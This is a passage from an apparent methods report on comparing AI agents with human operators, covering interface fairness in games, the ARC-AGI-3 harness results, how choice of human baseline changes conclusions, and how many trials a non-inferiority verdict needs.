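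Suppose the telephone company also wants to test agents on the desk job of refunding customers it has charged twice. A clerk reads the complaint, finds the duplicate charge, checks the contract, issues the refund and writes to the customer. The table shows two versions of the test, with invented limits.

| | Screen and mouse | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A picture of the whole screen | Text output of each command, including full customer records |
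| Actions | Moving the mouse, clicking, scrolling, typing | Any command or script, including one that changes many records |
| Rate and delay | At most two pictures and five inputs a second; programs load at their normal speed | One command at a time; results arrive at once |
| Memory and notes | Everything seen and thought during the shift, plus a notepad on the desktop | The same, plus any files the test-taker writes |
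| Tools | Billing program, document reader, email, calculator | Database client, text search, Python, a mail command |
| Outside help | Company handbook and one supervisor, by chat; no web or chatbots | The same |

If the company has overcharged 200 customers and each refund takes two minutes on the screen, the batch takes nearly seven hours. On the command line, an agent that can program may finish in minutes by listing all 200 with one query and refunding them with a short script. Both results are correct for the same model. But a clerk who is excellent on the screen may not know how to write the query, so the command-line version needs different operators, perhaps database administrators, and tests a different job.

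The company could also have its clerks use the screen and the agent use the command line. It would then learn which arrangement clears the backlog faster, which is useful to know before buying, but not how much of the difference came from the agent's ability.

Delay is easy to overlook because lists of features rarely include it. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which new controls let a model adjust a robot's speed and send several commands without waiting for a further response between them. With the same model, successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

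Before the real cases, every agent and human should do a few exercises that require no knowledge of billing, such as copying an account number, pressing the smallest button on the screen and reopening a file they had open ten minutes earlier. An agent that can't do these will also fail at refunds, even if it knows how to handle them.

### Cameras and reaction times

Arguments about interfaces intensified in 2018 and 2019, when AI systems began to beat professionals at fast video games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed several of these cases. DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a war game on a map too large to fit on a player's screen. In private matches it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, while observing the whole map at once, apart from the areas that the game hides. A later version, which had to move a camera around the map much as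 a person does, lost a live match to MaNa. The loss suggests that the wider view had helped, but one match can't prove it, and MaNa could have learnt from the earlier games against the program.

OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the five-a-side game *Dota 2*, had a larger advantage. At any moment it received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, which a person can get only by clicking on each unit. It acted by specifying an ability, a target and an offset, whereas a person has to combine key presses with imprecise mouse movements. OpenAI gave it a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable with a human's. The AI researcher Mike Cook pointed out that it still interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people.

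OpenAI Five's reaction time appeared to match that of human players, but the agent received the game state as structured data and could select a target directly. A human player has to find the right character on a crowded screen and move the mouse to it. Limiting an agent's reaction time does little to make the comparison fair if the agent can skip the steps that take people most of their time.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games over four days against players around the world, although one human team beat it ten times in a row. These results are good evidence that a program with structured data can win at *Dota 2*, but because OG played through a different interface, they are much weaker evidence that the program understands the game better than OG does.

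### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan and colleagues drew up seven dimensions of fairness from cases like these. Input fairness means both sides receive the same information in the same form. Output fairness means they can take the same actions, with the same limits on speed, strength and precision. Experience fairness means they have spent equal time playing under the same conditions, including time on closely related games. Knowledge fairness means they have equal access to what others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings.

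Compute fairness would mean both sides have the same computational power, though nobody has a good unit for comparing a brain with a data centre. Comparing them by watts, neurons, positions searched or money leads to different results. Psychological fairness means both sides are equally exposed to fear, joy and fatigue. Common-sense fairness means both know the same things about the world outside the game, such as that coins are worth collecting and that a cracked wall will probably break.

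They conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. This is hard to dispute if fairness means equality in all seven respects. Even the first can't be achieved, because a program that plays from the pixels on the screen still doesn't see as a person does. It has no blind spot or blurred peripheral vision, and it can judge much more accurately whether a target is within range.

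However, no contest between people meets this standard. Canaan and colleagues note that human competitions regulate input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treat most other differences as part of a player's skill. In chess, studying more or staying calmer than an opponent is not considered cheating. A rule that applies only when one player is a machine needs a separate justification.

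Equalising everything would also remove much of what an evaluator wants to measure. If the refund agent does well because it never gets tired, or because it has read a great deal about billing, the company has good reason to expect the same in everyday use. Differences in experience, knowledge, psychology and common sense are part of what is being tested, so the evaluator should record them where possible but not try to remove them. The exception is knowledge of the test itself, such as having already seen the complaints in it. The evaluator should also report the computing power used, as part of what the agent costs to run.

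Their conclusion is stronger against the broader claim that winning at a game shows human-level intelligence, which they wrote the paper to refute. They add that results from unequal contests can still be useful. Fast actions and access to more data than a person could absorb may be very useful in an office, even if they are unfair in a game.

Of their arguments, the one about tools matters most to someone designing a matched-operator test. If a chess program may search through future positions, it seems fair to give the human player spare boards to try out moves on. By the same reasoning, the human should also get the program's look-up tables and eventually the program itself, and then the same algorithm would choose the moves for both sides. This was far-fetched in 2019, but today a refund clerk with a web browser can paste a complaint into a chatbot built on the same model as the agent.

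The evaluator has to decide which tools the clerks may use based on the purpose of the comparison, because fairness alone doesn't settle it. To compare the agent with human skill, the evaluator should block the chatbot. If the company wants to compare the agent with its office as it runs now, and the clerks already use an assistant, the evaluator should let them keep it.

### Competence and performance

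In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) draws on the study of infants and animals to address unequal conditions. He uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or has the internal capacity to do, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show it. For example, native English speakers lose their way in a long sentence with nested clauses because their working memory runs out, even though they know the grammar.

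Babies know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands can hide this knowledge. They drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry. When psychologists instead showed them puppet shows, a test that did not depend on their hands, the babies stared longer at objects that floated than at objects that rested on a surface, as if surprised.

Accommodating a limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learnt some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone says that after such a failure we might feel safer concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

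He recommends three remedies for comparisons between humans and machines: put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the human, or adapt the task to each. In the refund job, limiting the machine means making the agent work from screenshots at a clerk's speed. Limiting the human might mean giving clerks the same raw text that the agent reads, with nothing to look at between actions. To adapt the task, the evaluator gives the clerk the screen and the agent the text, and makes sure both contain the same facts and allow the same changes.

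Alignment requires the most judgement of these, although it sounds the fairest. The text version might leave out a red warning that every clerk notices, or include a hidden field that clerks can't see. An evaluator can check by listing the facts needed for each case and confirming that both versions supply them.

Firestone wrote mainly about image recognition, where researchers wanted to know whether machines perceive the world as people do. An employer is often more interested in performance. If an agent chooses the right refund but keeps missing the button, the customer doesn't get the money. Limiting the machine is the right choice for that employer's test, because the job has the same limits. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do with better software would want to keep missed buttons from affecting the result.

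The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two ways human standards can distort the comparison. Evaluators may take a failure as proof that a model lacks a competence when something incidental got in its way. They may also dismiss a success because the model used a different method from a person's. In a screen-and-mouse test, evaluators risk the first mistake whenever the agent has trouble with the mouse. A Motherboard article's complaint that OpenAI Five's advantages were "basically cheating" comes close to the second, but it was mostly about what the agents could see and press, which is a legitimate objection in a contest with people.

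### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, built ARC-AGI-3 from 135 small puzzle games. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes an interface that gives the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal.

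ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models got the same prompt and the same list of actions, and that the organisers told neither that this was an ARC test. Each person had a single attempt at a game. The organisers prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. For models, *ARC-AGI-3* limits actions instead of time, to five times the human median for each level.

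People saw the coloured grid and played with buttons and a keyboard. Models received each grid as text and replied with an action. ARC Prize says that neither side had an advantage in information, which is fair for the contents of the grid. This resembles Firestone's third remedy, since each side gets the same facts in a form it can use. The same can't be said of memory, where the interface made the most difference.

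In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

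| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*Scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps out of public view but sends to model providers during tests. They combine the levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with human players.*

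The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning settings, but the Adapter scored at least 35 points higher than the Standard harness at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but one possibility is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

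OpenAI had already argued that memory was the problem. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined how the official harness ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

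A grid has 4,096 cells, so at about one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold roughly 42 grids. These cover fewer moves if a move produces an animation. The sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could lose access to the start of the level before reaching the end. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction. It estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

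OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect from the same two features. When OpenAI published its figures, The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness for ranking models against one another, but a weaker one for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. In this respect, the Adapter matches the human testers' conditions more closely.

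ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while relying on its own visible notes. That may be a reasonable demand to make of an AGI, but the human testers didn't face it. The testers, however, had no scratch pad, while Astra filled its notes in the Standard harness with a compact algebraic shorthand for object positions, inferred rules and planned moves. Some testers would surely have done better with paper and pencil. A closer comparison would let the model keep its reasoning and give the people a notepad.

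ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human tests had different conditions. The evaluator could still match the conditions by comparing Astra with programmers who have the same code editor.

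ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game beat it. Across the 25 public games, its data list 342 attempts and 145 wins, or 42 per cent. In one of these games only 2 of 14 attempts succeeded, and in another all 10 did. Astra's 99.9 per cent therefore compares with the combined wins of a panel of people, and no single tester is known to have come close to winning every game.

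Those 342 attempts were at the public games, while Astra's scores come from the semi-private ones, so the percentages are not directly comparable. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as the easier set, but ARC Prize's later testing policy says they are harder. The comparison of actions doesn't have this problem. With the Adapter at full effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average.

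OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. Press reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so about 40 per cent of the apparent rise from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent was due to the change of harness.

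### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A matched-operator test gives the agent the same interface that the human operators use and measures the agent's success rate at a task. It then checks whether that rate is lower than the operators' own rate by more than the non-inferiority margin.

Someone who wants to misuse the agent can choose any interface they can buy or build, so the danger depends on the highest success rate among these interfaces, *s*\*. Since they can always give the agent a screen and a mouse, *s*\* is at least as large as *s*(*H*). A high score through a human-style interface therefore shows that the agent can do something dangerous, but a low score doesn't rule this out, because *s*\* could be anywhere from that score to 100 per cent.

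In ARC Prize's early results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one public game with no added harness. It scored 97.1 per cent with a harness from researchers at Duke University that let it write code to search its own history. An evaluator who took the first score as proof that the model couldn't play the game would have been wrong.

On another game, Opus 4.6 scored zero both with and without the Duke harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably concludes that a harness that works on some games may not work on others, and that a model's score with a harness partly reflects the ingenuity of the people who built it. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's general intelligence, so it keeps specially engineered harnesses off its official leaderboard. But an evaluator checking whether a model is dangerous has to account for human ingenuity, because someone misusing the model can supply it.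 The two zeros show that Opus 4.6 failed with two interfaces, but it might still be able to play the game with a different one.

The same limit applies to every claim of inability. An evaluator can try ten interfaces and report the best score, but an eleventh might do better. Each serious failed attempt makes inability more likely, as the sign-language lessons did for Nim, so a safety claim should describe how hard the evaluators looked. Evaluators should also leave a margin between the best score they found and the level they would consider dangerous.

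The evaluator can narrow the search to what a plausible misuser could obtain, since a small-time fraudster won't have a laboratory's engineers and it might seem unfair to hold developers responsible for an interface that nobody has built yet. A realistic search should still start with the features that the provider already sells, because retained reasoning and compaction were ordinary settings that OpenAI offered to its customers.

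The best interface for an agent is sometimes the one humans use. An old billing program may have no command line, so an agent that can use the screen can get into it while one limited to text can't. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, do much of their work at a command line, so the human's interface and the agent's best one may be nearly the same. Success through a human-style interface is also worrying because a misuser can then use the agent on any software made for people without first building a special connection.

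If an evaluator gives the agent a better interface than the operators have, the score may exaggerate how well the agent would do in their place. The evaluator therefore needs to test the agent on the operators' interface to claim that it is as good as they are, but on the best interface available to claim that it is safe.

Suppose a telephone company fears that someone will use an agent to obtain fraudulent refunds. Using the screen, the agent succeeds in 40 of 100 staged attempts, while experienced fraud investigators posing as thieves succeed in 60. With a command line, the agent succeeds in 90. The company can truthfully report that the agent is worse at this kind of fraud than skilled people using the same screen, but it would be wrong to report that the agent poses less of a threat than they do.

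## Choosing, equipping and timing the human operators

In the refund-fraud example, the agent succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts on the screen, while experienced fraud investigators succeeded in 60. The agent's result could have looked harmless or alarming if different people had used the same screen. The evaluator chooses the operators and decides how much they practise, what earns them a bonus, how long they may take and what they may look up. All of these choices change the human baseline without changing the agent.

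### Which humans

The table gives invented results for five kinds of operator who attempt the same frauds through the same screen.

| Operators | Successes in 100 attempts | What the agent's 40 would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who have never seen a billing program | 5 | It can do something that most people can't do unaided |
| People with the skills of a likely thief | 25 | It is better at this fraud than the people the company already guards against |
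| Billing clerks | 35 | It does at least as well as ordinary staff |
| Experienced fraud investigators | 60 | It falls short of specialists |
| The best investigator in the country | 85 | It is a long way from the human limit |

An employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a job should compare it with professionals who do that job now. Outperforming the best available expert would support a claim of superhuman ability, but an agent that does worse than that expert may still be better than nearly everyone the employer could hire.

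Beating novices is weak evidence of an agent's skill. Novices matter more to an evaluator worried about misuse, because an agent might let untrained people do harm that used to require an expert. But outperforming novices doesn't show that the agent can help them. Measuring that help requires an uplift study, in which some people do the task with the agent and others do it with ordinary tools such as web search.

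Likely attackers are the natural comparison for a claim that an agent adds danger. Thieves are hard to recruit for research, so investigators are a convenient substitute, but they may know the company's defences better than a real thief would. That would raise the human baseline and make the agent look less threatening than it is.

An "expert baseline" also means little unless the evaluator names the field of expertise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In one of its invented sample reports, the microbiologists are specialists for only part of the test, averaging 71.2 per cent on questions in their own specialism and 58.3 per cent on the rest.

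### Contractors and maintainers

Knowing a particular workplace can matter more than general skill. To test this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed two groups on a handful of real jobs from a software project at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. One group was the staff who maintained the project, and the other was outside contractors from METR's usual pool of skilled professionals.

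Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the four jobs with times for both groups. A maintainer fixed one error in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes, and both fixes earned full marks. On another job, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113, but the contractor's work earned a quarter of the marks, so the true gap was wider than the difference in time. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools.

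The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. For example, a maintainer took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but the models failed this task in all of their roughly 30 runs. A contractor took 93 minutes on the same task, and nobody expected those models to complete tasks of that length consistently.

Four jobs from one project can't establish a general ratio, but they show how much the baseline can differ between two competent groups. Contractors are a suitable baseline for a claim that an agent could replace a skilled newcomer, and maintainers for a claim that it could replace the people who know the system. In security, an outsider breaking into a company's network for the first time is closer to the contractor, and a dishonest employee is closer to the maintainer.

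### Practice before the clock starts

Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

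The usual set-up would not have accurately timed tasks that take only seconds, because it added between a few seconds and tens of seconds to the measured time. METR therefore had its own employees do these tasks in a purpose-built web application, with a timer that started after the general instructions.

Operators who haven't practised are slower and make more mistakes, which lowers the baseline. They are suitable for testing a claim about people who are using the system for the first time, as a thief might be. A claim about replacing clerks needs operators who already know the billing program, since clerks use it every day.

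The agent has usually had some practice through its developers. METR, for example, built its harnesses using a separate set of tasks that it left out of the test. Human operators can likewise rehearse on similar refunds that don't count towards the score. An evaluator can plot their times during rehearsal and start the test once the times stop falling.

### Bonuses and giving up

METR's main human baseline comes from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The people who did them had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same software environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating. It paid bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others.

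Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Their main text gives a total of 558 attempts because it includes those on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research tasks. Besides failures, the discarded attempts included some on tasks outside the study and some that used AI tools METR had banned.

Kwa and colleagues report that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, because they could earn more by moving on to another task. Suppose a contractor is stuck on a task and sees a 20 per cent chance of earning a bonus of 100 by working for three more hours. Continuing is worth about 7 an hour. If the next task offers an 80 per cent chance of the same bonus after one hour, switching is worth 80 an hour. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, but the task length at which they succeeded half the time was only about an hour and a half, which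 the researchers consider artificially low.

Speed bonuses therefore suit a claim about staff who work under time pressure, but they lead to underestimates of what people can do when they persist. To measure that, it is better to pay for the hours worked and add a bonus for quality. In their sample report, McCaslin and colleagues pay participants this way, with bonuses that rise with the score, and also ask them afterwards how hard they tried.

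The harm from a poorly motivated group depends on the claim being tested. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, such a group produces a low baseline and can exaggerate a model's risk. That error is on the cautious side in a safety test, but it is expensive for the telephone company because a mediocre agent will appear to match the staff. A baseline that is too high can understate the risk, since a developer can truthfully report that its model is below expert level when the model already outperforms most people who would misuse it.

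### Averaging only the successes

METR rates the length of a task by the geometric mean of the successful human times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). Suppose five people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 3 hours, and the other three give up. The rating is √(2 × 3), or about 2.4 hours. If the three had kept going and finished in 10, 12 and 15 hours, the geometric mean of all five times would have been about 6.4 hours. Leaving out the people who found the task hardest makes it look less than half as long in this example.

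This matters because METR uses the ratings to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits the equation

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability and gives one half when *h* equals *t*. If every *t* were half its true value, *h* would also come out at half its true value. Comparisons between models and the rate of progress would be unaffected.

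But the error varies by task. People often failed more than half the time on the longest tasks, so those ratings are probably the most understated. If so, the horizons of the strongest models are underestimated by the largest factor, and progress looks slower than it is. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this.

They left the failures out because many people failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. If the three people in the example gave up for reasons like these, 2.4 hours may be about right. The evaluator can't tell why they gave up from the times alone, but can check the recordings.

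A matched-operator test that judges performance should include human failures in the score. In the example, two of five people succeeded within the limit, a rate of 40 per cent, so an agent that succeeds half the time outperforms them. If the evaluator compares the agent only with the people who succeeded, the human success rate becomes 100 per cent, and no agent can beat it.

### How the time limit picks the winner

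In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. For the human baseline, they recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in the field. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, assigning people to the papers they felt most confident about.

The participants worked part-time over four weeks. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, ran for 36 hours with a harness that prevented it from stopping early. It led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, while the participants were still trying to understand the paper. Its score then barely rose, and the participants overtook it after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the participants scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1.

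An evaluator with a twelve-hour limit would have concluded that o1 outperformed the operators. The point at which the operators overtook o1 is now out of date and is weak evidence about current agents, but the result of any test can depend on the time limit when the agent and the operators improve at different rates during the test. A short limit suits a claim about urgent work, such as getting money out before a bank freezes an account, while a long one suits a claim about projects. If the evaluator saves the work at intervals, as Starace and colleagues did, one test can support both claims.

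The 48 human hours in this comparison included time when experiments were left running overnight, so people did not spend all 48 hours actively working. The human score was the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average over three runs. If three people scored 20, 29 and 41 per cent, the best would be far ahead of o1, but their average of 30 would be only slightly ahead. Only the best performer on each paper continued after the first week, so we don't know what the others would have scored with more time. The researchers used the best of three to represent a strong specialist, which is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to how a typical specialist would perform.

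### Internet access and AI assistants

Internet access raises the human baseline wherever operators can look up what they don't know. It is appropriate for most claims about jobs or attackers, because workers and attackers have it too. Testing without it is appropriate for claims about what people know unaided, or about work in a building with no outside connection. If access is allowed, the answers may be online. Starace and colleagues let agents and people browse but blocked the original researchers' code, and they gave a score of zero to the 10 agent runs out of 646 that used a blocked source.

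An AI assistant can raise the baseline much further. METR banned AI tools for HCAST but allowed them for RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores on RE-Bench may be too high as a result. PaperBench compared o1 with people who could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) let people use the same model they were competing against, Claude Opus 4.8, through the programming assistant Claude Code. Each of the seven tasks involves building an AI agent for a business, for example to check invoices or answer bank customers. The builder has to question a simulated business user about what the company needs, and the finished agent is then scored on hidden cases. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The researchers compared their scores with the average of three successful builds by Opus 4.8 working alone.

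Averaged over the tasks, the people scored about 0.58 out of 1 and the model about 0.54. The model beat the human average on three tasks, but it beat both people only at making slides. Since both sides had Opus 4.8, the gap is a rough measure of what a person adds to it. Part of that seems to come from asking questions, as the people uncovered 83 per cent of the user's requirements and the model 59 per cent.

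The gap itself is too small to rely on. On a task about finding policy violations, one person scored 0.43 and the other 0.66, a difference almost six times as large as the overall gap. Two operators are clearly too few to settle a result this close. Srivastava and colleagues also counted only successful builds for the model, which favours the model just as METR's choice would favour people in a comparison of success rates.

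Like the refund clerks' chatbot, an AI assistant should be available to the operators when the agent is compared with today's office, but not when it is compared with human skill alone. A baseline with AI assistants goes out of date when a better assistant appears, so the evaluator has to report which model the operators used and when. A baseline without AI lasts longer, but a ban is hard to enforce on anyone with a browser, so screen recordings like METR's are now almost necessary.

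### Borrowed people and missing deadlines

The cheapest way to get a human baseline is to reuse data that somebody else has already collected. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ten psychology experiments in a web browser, including memory tests and a repeated game of trust. No people did the *CogArena* versions, and 24 of the paper's 31 accuracy baselines come from data that the original studies released.

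The benchmark scores accuracy as Φ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*), where *x* is the agent's result, *μ* and *σ* are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. An agent that matches the average person scores 0.5. If people in the original study averaged 80 per cent correct with a standard deviation of 10, an agent that gets 70 per cent scores 0.16. But if the new version has smaller pictures or less clear instructions, people might average 70 per cent on it too, and then the agent's score should be 0.5. The only way to tell whether the agent is worse than people or the new version is harder is to test people on the new version.

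The timing also differed between agents and people. The experiments can set a deadline for each response, but the researchers switched these deadlines off for the agents so that a slow reply wouldn't count as a missed answer. The agents took up to about ten times as long as people to respond, except when judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, which took them about twelve times as long. Most of the delay came from processing a screenshot and producing an action.

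Without deadlines, the results can show what an agent can remember or decide when it has time, but not that it could take part in the experiment as a person does. Fernandez and colleagues make no claim about how agents compare with people on *CogArena*, and they put collecting human data first on their list for the next release. The website already serves the experiments to human visitors, so the remaining work is mostly recruitment. They could also switch off the deadlines for some visitors to see how much the extra time helps.

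### What to report about the operators

A reader can correct for many of these choices, but only if the evaluator discloses them. The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, sets out what a report should contain when it includes a human baseline.

| | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many there were and their qualifications, including the field of any experts | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
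| Their results | Suitable summary statistics | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences from the AI's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated them, how long they actually took, and any problems on the day |

A report without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold set by an expert panel. The standard covers only reporting, so an evaluator could get full credit for honestly describing a badly chosen group.

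Much of the reasoning comes from a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which McCaslin and colleagues cite throughout. They credit it with the complaint that companies claim scores "above human average" without saying which humans. They also take from it the advice to work out the group's size in advance, watch for bias in recruitment, and imitate the conditions of likely attackers where possible. Another warning is about evaluators who shorten the human test to save money. If the clerks do 20 refunds and the agent does 100, the 20 may be easier than the rest.

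*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. STREAM was written for chemistry and biology benchmarks, but its questions about the operators apply equally well to tests in which they use a computer interface.

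### Measured and estimated times

Some published human times are estimated rather than measured. In the 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, 148 of 169 tasks had human baselines. Researchers estimated times for the other 21 from looser trial runs and similar tasks. Long tasks are the hardest to measure because they take days of a professional's time and many attempts fail. In METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. The UK AI Security Institute's 20-hour figure for its network range, a simulated network that agents try to break into, is also an estimate.

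Estimates of how long humans need can distort a trend as well as a single result. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. METR's contractors took longer than estimated on the easiest bugs, so the estimates made weak models look weaker than they were and progress from weak to strong models look faster. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on these tasks, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The researchers think the estimates may explain part of the difference.

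An estimate also depends on who is assumed to be doing the task. If the 20 hours are for somebody who already knows such networks well, a competent newcomer might need several times as long, as METR's contractors did. Estimated times are good enough for sorting tasks roughly by difficulty, but they can't show that an agent does the work as well as human operators, because no operator has done it under the test's conditions. Even one or two recorded attempts at the longest tasks would show whether the estimate is badly wrong.

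## Scoring the results and making the test repeatable

One or two recorded attempts can expose a bad estimate, but they can't show that an agent works as well as people do. The number of attempts needed to show that depends on how large a difference would matter, so the evaluator has to set both the difference and the number of attempts before the test begins.

### How many trials a verdict needs

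In an identification test, each trial is one judgment about whether the agent or a person produced something. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that judges are right less than 60 per cent of the time. The evaluator accepts a 5 per cent risk of claiming this when the true rate is 60 per cent (the one-sided error). The evaluator also wants an 80 per cent chance of being able to claim it if the judges are guessing, and so are right 50 per cent of the time (the power).

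In *n* trials, the share of correct judgments varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*). To keep the error at 5 per cent, the observed share has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below 60 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of that, the true share has to be another 0.842 standard errors lower. The gap of 10 points must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors:

0.10 = 2.487 × √(0.25/*n*), so *n* = 2.487² × 0.25/0.10² ≈ 155.

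With 155 trials, the evaluator can make the claim if the judges get 82 or fewer right. Judges who are consistently wrong would also meet this threshold, although they have detected a difference. Ruling out that case by showing that the true rate of correct answers is between 40 and 60 per cent takes about 215 trials.

A performance test has two uncertain rates, one for the agent and one for the operators. Suppose both really succeed 70 per cent of the time and the non-inferiority margin is 10 points. The variances of the two rates add up, so the calculation becomes

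*n* = 2.487² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.10² ≈ 260 attempts in each arm.

If the operators succeed in 182 of their 260 attempts, the agent needs at least 174 successes. The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number of attempts needed. For a 90 per cent success rate and a 5-point margin, it gives about 445 attempts in each arm, while *artbin*, a program for planning medical trials, gives 457.

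| Agent's true success rate | Operators' true success rate | Margin | Attempts in each arm, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 10 points | 260 |
| 70% | 70% | 8 points | 410 |
| 70% | 70% | 5 points | 1,040 |
| 75% | 70% | 10 points | 110 |
| 65% | 70% | 10 points | 1,080 |

If an agent is slightly better than the operators, an evaluator needs far fewer attempts to show that it meets the margin than if it is slightly worse but still within it. An evaluator who chooses the number of attempts by assuming the agent and the operators are equal will probably get no clear answer if the agent is slightly worse.

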